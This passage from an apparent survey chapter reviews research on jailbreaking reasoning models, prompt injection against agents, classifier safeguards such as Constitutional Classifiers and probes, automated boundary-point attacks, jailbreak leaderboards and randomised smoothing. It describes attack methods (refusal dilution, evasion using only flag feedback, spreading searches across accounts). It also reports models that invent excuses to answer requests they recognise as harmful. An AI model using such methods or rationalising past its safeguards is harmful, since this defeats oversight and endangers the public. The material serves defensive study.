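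| Prompts from other levels that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The most reasoning roughly doubled the attackers' work, but they still succeeded about once in every 23 attempts.

Longer reasoning made little difference when the adaptive attacker could reword harmful requests freely. Within a few attempts, the attacker usually found a wording that showed no obvious bad intent and that the model could answer without clearly violating OpenAI's policies. For example, the automatic grader marked as harmful a general account of how people had plagiarised in the past. Zaremba and colleagues blame a mismatch between the grader and the policies. They may be right, but in that case the test can't show whether reasoning helps with such requests.

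Attackers can also change how much a model reasons. A "think less" attack made o1-mini, and to a smaller extent o1-preview, reason less and make more mistakes. A monitor could flag unusually short reasoning, but at every level except the lowest, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in the median case. The long reasoning may not have caused those failures, since a confusing attack could cause both the long reasoning and the failure. Still, a developer can't assume that a model that reasoned for a long time checked the request carefully.

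### When the attacker can see the reasoning

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025), Wu, Xiang and colleagues ran similar tests on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They gave each model a reasoning budget of 100 to 16,000 tokens. Software cut off the reasoning when it reached the budget and added the word "Wait" if the model began to stop early.

With the larger budget, one model, QwQ-32B, ignored injected instructions in 75% of cases, up from about 35%. In tests of prompt extraction, where an attacker tries to get a model to reveal a secret from its instructions, it kept the secret in about 80% of cases, up from 60%. But the models' refusal rates for harmful requests hardly changed, with Qwen3-8B's staying at around 70% throughout.

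Wu and colleagues told the models not to follow instructions in the data, so longer reasoning gave them more opportunity to apply a stated rule. Harmful requests are often more ambiguous. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes, as a more general explanation, that extra reasoning helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. Extra reasoning therefore helps most in models that are already robust, and a developer can increase the benefit by first training the model on attacked inputs.

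All these figures are based only on the final answer. When Wu and colleagues counted a failure whenever forbidden material appeared in the reasoning, longer reasoning made the models less safe. When the input contained injected instructions, the robustness of R1-Qwen-14B fell from about 90% with 100 tokens of reasoning to below 20% with 16,000.

The argument is that each visible token is another chance to go wrong, much like another attempt by an attacker. If every token has at least a one in 10,000 chance of being forbidden, the formula for repeated attempts gives at least about a 1% chance that a forbidden token appears within 100 tokens, and at least about an 80% chance within 16,000. Part of the decline follows from how it is measured, because a longer chain can't remove a forbidden token that has already appeared.

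Whether this matters depends on what the attacker wants. A secret that appears in visible reasoning has leaked even if the final answer withholds it, and dangerous instructions are just as useful in the reasoning as in the answer. But in a prompt injection, the attacker usually needs the model to act, so a planted instruction that appears only in the reasoning may do no harm. Wu and colleagues make the same distinction.

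OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually hide their models' reasoning, but this only partly solves the problem. Some models use tools while they reason, and a tool call takes effect immediately, even if the model later decides against it. Wu and colleagues simulated this by telling models without real tools that they could make calls inside their reasoning. Phi-4-reasoning avoided unsafe calls in every case with a budget of 100 tokens, but in only about 87% of cases with 8,000. People can also get models to reveal hidden reasoning. In a 2025 competition, participants succeeded at least ten times each with o1-preview and o1-mini, in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

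### An attack that makes the model reason for longer

In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) presented a black-box attack that gets a model to reason at length about something harmless before it deals with a harmful request. They compared the attack with three earlier attacks on reasoning models, using 100 harmful requests.

| Model | Success rate of the best earlier attack | Success rate of Chain-of-Thought Hijacking |
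|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 65% | 94% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 66% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22% | 94% |

The attack also succeeded on every request against four other models, including DeepSeek-R1.

Zhao and colleagues explain these results by "refusal dilution", in which a signal that triggers refusals weakens as harmless reasoning accumulates. They looked for this signal in Qwen3-14B, whose activations they could inspect, and found a single direction that affects refusals. Removing it raised the share of harmful requests the model answered from 11% to 91%, while adding it cut the share for harmless requests from 94% to 1%.

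Zhao and colleagues then put between 1,000 and 47,000 tokens of harmless reasoning before the answer. The refusal signal for harmful requests weakened as the reasoning grew longer, while the signal for harmless requests barely changed. The model also gave less weight to the words of the harmful request relative to the harmless material. They identified the network components where this shift was clearest, and disabling those components weakened the refusal signal more than disabling the same number chosen at random.

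This is good evidence about Qwen3-14B, but the commercial models may also fail for other reasons. The attack embeds the request in other material and revises the wording after each failure, so length is probably only part of the cause. On GPT-5-mini, the attack succeeded on 72% of 50 requests with minimal reasoning effort, 76% with low effort and 68% with high effort. These rates differ by at most four requests, so raising the effort had no clear effect.

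The results are compatible with those on the o1 models. A developer's effort setting affects how long a model reasons, but the hijacking attack influences what it reasons about. If the model spends the extra time on an unrelated problem, it has no more opportunity to check the request.

*Capability-Routed Guard* (2026) again found a 100% success rate for the hijacking attack on unprotected models. The paper then tested a guard, software that separates the permitted task from untrusted text, decides how much reasoning to allow and audits the result. The guard cut the success rate to 15% or less on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini for every kind of attack tested. However, the hijacking attack predates the guard, so it was not designed to defeat it.

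### Recognising a risk and answering anyway

Models can also reason their way out of a refusal without any attacker. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) studied models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters that had received extra training in reasoning, mostly on maths or code. The models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of 313 plainly harmful requests before this training, and to between 60% and 95% afterwards. Yong and Bach counted any answer rated 2 or more on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5 as harmful, which probably inflates these rates.

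In 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, the reasoning included an excuse that the user hadn't given. For example, when asked how to steal customers' credit card details, one model reasoned that the user might be a security professional testing defences. In more than 85% of these cases, the model had already identified the request as harmful. When Yong and Bach asked directly whether the requests were safe, the models correctly answered no 95% to 99% of the time.

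*When Models Outthink Their Safety* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern on 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection that includes disguised harmful requests. Models had recognised the risk in nearly 80% of the unsafe cases, and DeepSeek-R1 had done so in 93.7%. Across the five models analysed in detail, 57% to 59% of these failures occurred because the model assumed that a warning would make the answer acceptable. In most of the rest, the model invented a harmless purpose.

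These percentages cover only the failures, so they don't show how often a model that recognises a risk goes on to ignore it. Better detection alone would probably prevent few of these failures, because the measurement step of the control loop often worked but the correction didn't follow.

Training can fix much of this. Yong and Bach raised one model's refusal rate above 95% by adding as few as 50 examples of safety reasoning. Mao and colleagues rewrote the parts of the reasoning where models had gone wrong and trained the models on the corrected versions. For Qwen3-32B, this cut the attack success rate from 35.2% to 3.2% on WildJailbreak and from 80.4% to 17.1% for PAIR. The model's score on a hard maths test stayed about the same, but its score on a difficult science test fell from 65.7% to 62.4%.

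### Training models to override bad reasoning

An attacker who can prefill the start of a model's reasoning can supply the excuse directly. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*. They copied the first 200 words of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's reasoning into a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. The larger model's share of safe answers to harmful requests fell from 72% to 35%. When they copied the larger model's reasoning into the smaller one, the smaller model's share rose from 14% to 51%.

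Their training method, RECAP, makes models practise overriding such reasoning. About half of the safety prompts come with bad reasoning from another model already in place. This reasoning leads towards answering harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Only the final response is rewarded, so the model has to override the bad reasoning to score well.

When every harmful prompt during training came with bad reasoning already inserted, models didn't learn to start reasoning safely by themselves. Models given good reasoning did worse than models trained without any inserted reasoning, because they could earn the reward just by continuing what they were given.

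The table compares RECAP with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same prompts, for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The first five rows give the share of safe responses.

| Test | Before training | Ordinary training | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of reasoning replaced | 45.1% | 79.2% | 98.7% |
| All reasoning replaced | not reported | 70.3% | 98.1% |
| WildJailbreak | 24.4% | 72.9% | 88.8% |
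| GCG | 30.2% | 71.0% | 88.1% |
| Requests disguised as code, hardest version | 16.2% | 51.9% | 78.9% |
| Score for helpfulness on harmless requests (XSTest) | 90.4% | 78.0% | 91.9% |

When the attacker replaced all the reasoning, RECAP was 28 percentage points safer than ordinary training on this model and 23 points safer on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Peng and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 35% for this test.

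The RECAP paper also tested whether repeated attacks could weaken the correction. After each response, the attacker told the model to disregard the discussion so far and inserted the bad reasoning again. Over three rounds, 98.7%, 98.1% and 97.4% of responses from the RECAP-trained model were safe, compared with 79.2%, 70.3% and 69.7% from a model with ordinary training. Out of 313 requests, the RECAP-trained model failed on four in the first round and eight in the third.

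Peng and colleagues designed both tests to get around RECAP's correction, but the inserted reasoning came from a weak model and nobody optimised it against RECAP. A stronger test would search for reasoning that RECAP-trained models fail to override. Attacks that changed the request succeeded more often, up to 21% of the time, so RECAP's near-perfect scores apply mainly to attacks that resemble its training.

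Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-ReSET*, argue that another model's bad reasoning covers too few of the mistakes a model makes itself. Their method, like Adversarial Self-Distillation, trains on the model's own failures:

1. A separate guard model reads the reasoning and labels each point as safe or unsafe.
2. If it finds two unsafe points in a row, software cuts the reasoning off at the first unsafe point and stores it.
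3. The model later continues from the stored reasoning and earns a reward if its response is safe.
4. New failures replace the oldest ones, so the collection keeps up with the model's current mistakes.

The next table gives the share of safe responses. In the hijacked reasoning test, the attacker uses reasoning that looks harmless to make the request seem gradually less serious.

| Model and test | Ordinary training | RECAP | Self-ReSET |
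|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B, WildJailbreak | 70.5% | 74.9% | 91.3% |
| Llama-8B, WildJailbreak | 87.8% | 93.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, WildJailbreak | 82.8% | 80.2% | 95.1% |
| Qwen-7B, hijacked reasoning | 3.0% | 2.0% | 23.5% |
| Llama-8B, hijacked reasoning | 1.0% | 10.5% | 37.0% |

Self-ReSET caused little over-refusal, as all three models still answered more than 96% of harmless XSTest prompts. The comparison with RECAP holds only within this study, because Zhang and colleagues used their own data to train models with both methods. They also scored the Llama model, before training it with either method, at 48.8% on WildJailbreak, twice Peng and colleagues' figure.

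Hijacked reasoning is the hardest test here, and it still defeated Self-ReSET in most cases, possibly because training can store only the reasoning that the guard flags as unsafe, and this attack hides the point where the reasoning goes wrong.

### Reasoning models in late 2026

In the clearest recent comparison, longer reasoning made prompt injection only slightly less successful. Yin, Jin and colleagues (*Climbing the Hill*, 2026) trained a small language model to write injections, moving it from weaker to stronger targets so that it always had some successes to learn from. They tested it on 560 cases in which an AI agent reads planted text while shopping, using the coding site GitHub or doing everyday tasks. The table shows the small model's success against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra.

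| Reasoning effort | Success per attempt | Success within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 19.4% | 48.4% |
| Medium | 18.3% | 45.0% |
| High | 17.6% | 43.6% |

Both rates fall steadily, though some of the difference could be due to chance. The choice of model mattered far more than the effort setting. At medium effort, the same attacker succeeded within ten attempts in 93.8% of cases against GPT-5.6 Luna and in 47.3% against the newer GPT-6 Luna, which the attacker had never trained on.

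On AgentDojo, standard injections never succeeded against GPT-5.6 Terra, just as they had failed against GPT-5 Mini, but the trained attacker succeeded within ten attempts in 29.9% of cases. Extra reasoning helped only a little, which does not fit well with the idea that it helps robust models most, unless the trained attacks were too unlike anything in Terra's training.

Reasoning didn't stop repeated attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 either. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported figures from Anthropic's February 2026 documentation for an agent that operated a graphical interface with extended thinking turned on. Without safeguards, injections succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. With safeguards, they still succeeded 57.1% of the time within 200 attempts. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, so the success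 rate depends heavily on what the agent can do and read.

A buyer also can't assume that a newer model is safer. In *INFUSE* (2026), a test of prompt injection, attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5, 12.6% against the later GPT-5.4 and 8.4% against the small GPT-5 Nano. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests. Static disguises almost always failed, but adaptive searches broke all three models, and robustness didn't improve consistently from one version to the next.

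There is less evidence on how reasoning effort affects recent models' responses to harmful requests, and the GPT-5-mini test showed no clear benefit. Longer reasoning is therefore most useful when the model has an explicit rule to apply, such as ignoring instructions in a document. A developer who uses it only for security pays for extra tokens on every request, including the great majority that are not attacks. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the largest reasoning budget was 160 times the smallest. Attackers can also raise this cost, since Chain-of-Thought Hijacking often kept models reasoning for more than five minutes per request.

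## Testing separate classifiers that screen each exchange

A reasoning model judges a request while working on it, so an attack that changes its reasoning can change its judgement too. Many companies therefore screen each exchange with a second model, a classifier that only estimates how likely the exchange is to contain forbidden help.

### Why a second model can help

A chatbot learns to follow instructions, play roles and continue the text it is given, and jailbreaks exploit those behaviors. A classifier learns only to sort text into harmful and harmless, so a role-play that jailbreaks the chatbot may have no effect on the classifier. The attacker then needs one input that defeats both, as in the joint search that Zhan and colleagues ran against detectors.

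The narrower task also makes a classifier easier to maintain. A company can train it on a single subject, such as chemical weapons, and replace it without changing the chatbot. A blocked user usually learns only that the system blocked the exchange, so an attacker can't tell whether a failed attempt came close to working.

Limiting an attacker's feedback may add little protection if the screen is weak. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, had a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, review its own answers in a fresh context that left out the attacker's prompt. Together with two protective prompts, this check cut the attack success rate in a static test from 34.0% of 300 harmful requests to 9.7%. An attacking model given ten attempts per request succeeded on 45.0% of requests. When the researchers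 hid the replies from the attacker, it still succeeded on 41 of a sample of 100, so most of its success came from repeated attempts. Blind retrying works much less well when a classifier blocks nearly every attack, as the strongest commercial ones do.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the best-documented commercial system, which Anthropic built to keep its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a written list of permitted and restricted content. It might permit explaining the properties of household chemicals, for example, and restrict advice on purifying controlled ones. The training works like this:

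1. A model trained to be helpful but not to refuse writes requests covering the whole list, along with harmful and harmless answers.
2. Software multiplies these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and adding known jailbreak techniques.
3. A model reads descriptions of known attacks and invents new ones.
4. Two classifiers learn from all this material and from a pool of ordinary harmless text.

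One classifier reads the request. The other reads the answer as the chatbot writes it, and estimates after each token whether the complete answer will be harmful. Its verdict after $k$ tokens is the highest estimate so far:

$$p_k = \max_{j \le k}\ \sigma(z_j)$$

$z_j$ is the raw score after token $j$, and $\sigma$ converts it into a probability. Once an answer has looked dangerous, a harmless ending can't lower its score. When the score passes a threshold, the system stops the answer.

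To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across many forbidden requests. The participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. Nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. However, the prototype refused many more harmless requests than later versions did. The attacks also exposed a software error that a test of the classifier alone would have missed. The system kept sending up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, and one participant benefited from this in a report that at first looked like a universal jailbreak.

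Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version. It blocked over 95% of static, automatically generated attacks, compared with 14% for the model alone. It needed 23.7% more computation and raised the share of real traffic refused by 0.38 percentage points. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) reports that people spent about 3,700 hours attacking one version of the system over seven days. Four of them got harmful answers to all eight target questions, and one of the four had a fully universal jailbreak.

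### A cheap probe in front of a stronger classifier

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found two general weaknesses in this pair of classifiers. Attackers could scatter the parts of a request through harmless material, so that the first classifier missed it. They could also get the chatbot to answer in code words, which the second classifier couldn't interpret without seeing the request. Anthropic addressed both with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. It needed about 50% more computation than the old pair.

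The final version saves most of that cost by starting with a probe, a simple formula applied to the chatbot's own activations. At token $t$ its score is

$$z_t = W \cdot \psi_t + b$$

where $\psi_t$ is the list of activations from all the layers, and training sets the weights $W$ and the constant $b$. The chatbot has already computed $\psi_t$ in order to write its answer, so the probe costs almost nothing.

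Such a probe is harder to train because a harmful answer often starts harmlessly. If two answers share an opening paragraph and only one goes on to describe a weapon, ordinary training would push the probe to rate the shared paragraph as 50% likely to be harmful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave more weight to the tokens that the probe already rated as harmful, so that training would focus on the point where the answer becomes harmful rather than on the opening. They also averaged the score over 16 tokens, since otherwise a single odd token could cause a whole answer to be flagged.

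If the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Combining the probe with the classifier worked better than using either alone on about 7,000 recorded jailbreak exchanges. The two tended to make different mistakes, more so than two ordinary classifiers did, whereas a writer and critic with the same weights usually make similar ones.

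The next table compares four versions. An attack is high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Computation, relative to the older pair | High-risk attacks found per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
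| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is large and well supported. Anthropic reports in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* that screening now takes about 1% of the computation needed to run the chatbot.

The evidence for better security is weaker, because the rates come from only 13, 2, 5 and 1 high-risk attacks. Attackers made about 198,000 attempts on the final system over more than 1,700 hours. At the older pair's rate, that many attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk attacks on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system, compared with four for the older pair, but this too could be luck. The third system shows the risk of relying on such results, because no participant in the prize programme found a universal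 jailbreak for it, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Anthropic also describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. The rate is about a third lower than that of the older pair in the table, and the two intermediate systems refused less often. One refusal in 2,000 requests would hardly bother most users. But the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did, so chemists and biologists probably get more of the refusals.

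The design's obvious weak point is that the stronger classifier sees only the traffic that the probe sends it, which was about 5.5%. An early design by Bayoumi and colleagues had the same problem because it protected only the prompts that a classifier rated as risky. That classifier rated 116 of 300 harmful prompts as safe, and these accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. Anthropic's probe is much better trained, but an attacker who gets past it still avoids the second stage.

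### An automated attack on two commercial systems

In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, announced an automated attack on classifiers of this kind. AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that the attack found universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and for the classifier that screens requests to OpenAI's GPT-5. The attack relied only on whether the system flagged each query. Earlier automated attacks had required additional help, such as the classifier's confidence or a human-written jailbreak to start from.

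| | Constitutional Classifiers | GPT-5's input classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 660,000 | 800,000 |
| Cost of the queries | about $330 | about $210 |
| Average score before the attack | 0% | 0% |
| Average score after the attack | 25.5% | 75.6% |
| Best score in 50 tries per question | 39.9% | 94.3% |

The score is based on a checklist of technical details that a useful answer to a question about biological weapons would contain. With simple follow-up prompts, the average score against Anthropic's system rose to 68%. These averages leave out empty replies, so they overstate what a typical attempt would produce. The attacks count as universal because they were tested on questions that the search had not used.

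The attack targeted only the classifiers. AISI used a simple human-written jailbreak to get past the chatbot's own refusals, which it considers much easier to defeat.

Not everyone with $330 could have done this. AISI spent months developing the method and has withheld some details. A researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help. The search also set off a very large number of flags, which would probably have led to a ban on an ordinary account, but it ran on accounts exempt from bans. AISI also notes that Anthropic designed its classifiers to stop less skilled attackers with smaller budgets.

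AISI attacked the classifiers that were guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 27 November 2025. Anthropic began its trial of the probe system on 1 December, so AISI probably faced an earlier version. But Anthropic researchers later ran the same attack on the company's newer classifier, which did not stop it either.

### Watching patterns across queries

A classifier that judges each exchange separately treats an attacker's 600,000th query the same way as the first. Davies and colleagues argue that improving such a classifier will slow the attacker's search but probably won't prevent it. They recommend that companies also monitor traffic in batches for suspicious patterns across queries.

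Banning accounts after repeated flags could work because an attacker and an ordinary user look clearly different over many queries, even though the classifier can't distinguish them from any single query. Suppose the system flags a tenth of the 660,000 queries and the company bans an account after 20 flags. The attacker would need 3,300 accounts. An ordinary user whose harmless requests are refused at a rate of 0.05% would get one flag every 2,000 requests on average, and would almost never reach 20 by accident.

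The limit would be harder on a toxicologist. If the system flags 2% of her questions, she reaches 20 flags after about 1,000 requests. A company would need to recognise such users, for example by checking their employer, or lock them out. A patient attacker could also spread the search over many accounts and weeks, so the company has to look for similar queries across accounts as well as counting flags on each one.

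Monitoring works best while the attacker is still searching, because the search triggers many flags. The finished text is designed to avoid flags, and the attacker can pass it on to people who never ran a search. Once the search ends, the company has to find and block that text.

Companies have started to build this kind of protection. AISI told Anthropic and OpenAI about the attack at least six weeks before publishing, and both have developed measures against it. OpenAI says that the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra use more context from across conversations and are more conservative with accounts it considers higher-risk. It also trained the model itself to adjust its behaviour for users flagged as potentially high-risk. Neither company has published a test of how long an attacker using ordinary accounts would continue before being stopped.

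### How deployed systems compare

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, compared the leading models of four companies by estimating the cost of breaking each one. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks of jailbreaks, mostly from papers and public forums, and combined them into 1,000 random attacks and 500 chosen by an expert. They tested the attacks on 360 harmful requests in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive, and cyber. They counted an attack as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one area.

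| Model, July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,000 |

The gap between the two pairs is far too large to come from chance or from errors by the automatic judge, which missed about 24% of successful attacks and counted 2% of failed ones as successes. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered safeguards.

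The dollar figures apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. The $14,000 is the least that an attacker would probably have to spend to find a universal jailbreak by random search, if one exists among these combinations. It isn't the price of a known attack. Finding none in 1,000 random attacks shows with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of the combinations are universal jailbreaks. There are more than 100 million combinations, so up to about 300,000 could still work.

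In the technical report, $58 is the cost of an attack on Grok 4.5 that works in at least one area tested, and even the expert's attacks included no universal jailbreak for the model in biology. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates this result by describing the $58 attack as working in every area.

The test also left out every attack that adapts to its target, including AISI's. This explains how the same family of models can withstand 1,500 static attacks and still be jailbroken by experts. According to Penligent, a security company summarising OpenAI's documentation, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before its launch. Some took only hours, although the testers had extensive inside information that ordinary users wouldn't have.

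AISI usually measures how long its experts need to find a jailbreak. In December 2025 it reported that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, but that the time needed for biological misuse had risen 40-fold between two models released six months apart. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at AISI, Davies gives the times as about 10 minutes and more than seven hours. On one model, a jailbreak took about five hours for biological misuse but only 10 minutes for other harmful requests that its safeguards didn't focus on. Davies credits the progress mainly to deliberate investment, such as separate classifiers, and only slightly to models becoming more capable. In 2026, defeating cyber safeguards still took a similar number of hours. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that AISI needed six hours to find a universal cyber jailbreak for GPT-5.5.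 OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying the final version.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from a company that runs public jailbreaking competitions, has the newest figures. It gives the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards:

| Model, November 2026 | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
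| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

In Gray Swan's latest competition, from 16 to 27 November, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8% of the messages broke a model. The rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Only 1,179 participants broke any model, so skill still matters.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026) introduces a Safety Index that combines five tests, one of which uses common jailbreak techniques. The index rewards models for refusing harmful requests and for answering similar harmless ones, with more weight on the refusals. Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through their companies' own services, but it tests open models without any separate classifier. A low score for an open model may therefore be a poor guide to the safety of a product that adds a classifier to that model.

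None of these measures converts into another:

| Source | Who or what attacks | What it counts | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | Fixed combinations of known techniques | Attacks that work on at least 75% of requests in an area | Dollars |
| AISI | Experts who adapt, sometimes with inside information | Universal jailbreaks | Hours of work |
| Gray Swan's benchmarks | Single-turn and multi-turn jailbreaks | A single break | Share of attempts |
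| Artificial Analysis | Plain requests and common techniques | Refusals and harmless answers | Combined score |

A buyer can compare models within one of these tests, but not across them. A 1.4% chance of success per attempt and a price above $14,000 can describe equally good safeguards, because getting one successful answer is much easier than finding a method that works on three quarters of requests. The difference between AISI's $330 and FAR.AI's $14,000 also doesn't show that safeguards became 40 times stronger in eight months, because AISI's figure leaves out months of expert work and comes from a search that FAR.AI deliberately excluded.

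### What a successful attack yields

A jailbreak that impairs the model may produce answers too poor to be dangerous. Cunningham and colleagues found that two attacks on the older classifiers lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. Some companies might hope to count this loss of ability, often called the jailbreak tax, as a further safeguard.

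In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic applied 28 jailbreaks to harmless multiple-choice questions, mostly in biology, and measured how much worse the models did. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score, while the much more capable Opus 4.6, with maximum reasoning, lost 7.7%. Most of the jailbreaks hid the question in a cipher, which Haiku often couldn't decode.

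They also tested how well the attacks got past Anthropic's latest classifier, using 25 harmful biology prompts and three protected models.

| Attack | Exchanges that got past the classifier | Ability lost |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's automated attack | 92–100% | less than 5% |
| Best attack using injected text | 84% on two of the three models | 10–14% |
| Complex ciphers | 52–92% | about a third |
| Most others | close to 0% | varied |

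The classifier stopped most of the 28 attacks, and the ciphers that got through made the models much less useful. AISI's attack avoided that trade-off, probably because it adds text that misleads the classifier and leaves the question readable. Text that fooled the classifier more thoroughly didn't reduce the chatbot's ability any further.

The loss was larger on tasks that needed more reasoning. In a preliminary test where a version of Opus 4.6 worked as an agent on a longer biology task, a selection of the jailbreaks cut its performance by an average of 40%. The multiple-choice results may therefore overstate what an attacker could get from a jailbroken model over a whole project. They also cover only Claude models, and harmless questions are an imperfect substitute for harmful ones. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a company shouldn't count on jailbreaks to make its model less capable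 unless it has measured the loss for that model, attack and task.

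## What can be proved in place of testing

A certificate is a proof that no input in a stated set defeats the system, whatever the attacker's skill, budget or knowledge of the defence. The calculation for the toy controller was a certificate because it covered every series of pushes up to the limit. A large neural network is too complicated for such a calculation, so researchers often put a simple procedure around the network and prove something about the procedure.

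### Randomised smoothing

The best-known certificate for image classifiers comes from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019). The system makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, labels them all with an ordinary classifier, and outputs the most common label. Two similar pictures produce noisy copies that mostly overlap, so the classifier can't label the two sets very differently.

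Suppose there are only two classes, frog and ship. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the classifier labels a share $p$ of the noisy copies as frogs. The attacker adds a change $\delta$, whose size $\|\delta\|$ is the square root of the sum of its squared parts. The proof then goes like this:

1. The attack moves the whole cloud of noisy copies a distance $\|\delta\|$ without changing its shape.
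2. Nothing is known about the classifier except $p$, so the proof assumes the worst classifier that fits. This one divides the space with a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$, and the attack pushes the cloud straight towards it.
3. For a share $p$ of the original cloud to lie on the frog side, the boundary must be $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from the centre. Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share $p$ of the curve below it.
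4. Frogs keep their majority until the centre of the cloud reaches the boundary.

No change smaller than this distance can alter the label, so the certified radius is

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 2.33 and $R$ is about 1.16. After a change of size 1, the classifier would still label at least 63% of the noisy copies as frogs. Cohen and colleagues also prove that $p$ alone cannot guarantee a larger radius, because for any change larger than $R$, some classifier with the same $p$ would fail.

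The proof works for any classifier, including one with a purifier in front of it. Purifiers did badly as defences on their own, but a purifier inside a smoothed classifier can help it recognise noisy pictures. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) extended the proof to a diffusion model that adapts its denoising to each picture, and improved both certified and ordinary accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

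A radius of 1.16 is small. A change of size 1 can turn one colour value from black to white, or alter 1,000 values by 8 steps out of 255. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, and an attacker who changes each by the usual 8 steps moves the picture by 1.74, which is outside the certificate. More noise widens the radius but makes pictures harder to recognise, as Cohen and colleagues' results on ImageNet show:

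| Size of change | Pictures provably labelled correctly | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a neural network, so the system estimates it by sampling. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, $p$ is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 1.23 at $\sigma = 0.5$. Using 100,000 copies, all with the same label, raises the radius only to 1.91. According to *LipNeXt* (2026), even the small chance of a false certificate, typically below 0.1%, makes smoothing unsuitable where a guarantee must be absolute. The paper's alternative is a network designed to limit how fast its output can change with its input. This approach needs no sampling and now works for networks with a billion parameters.

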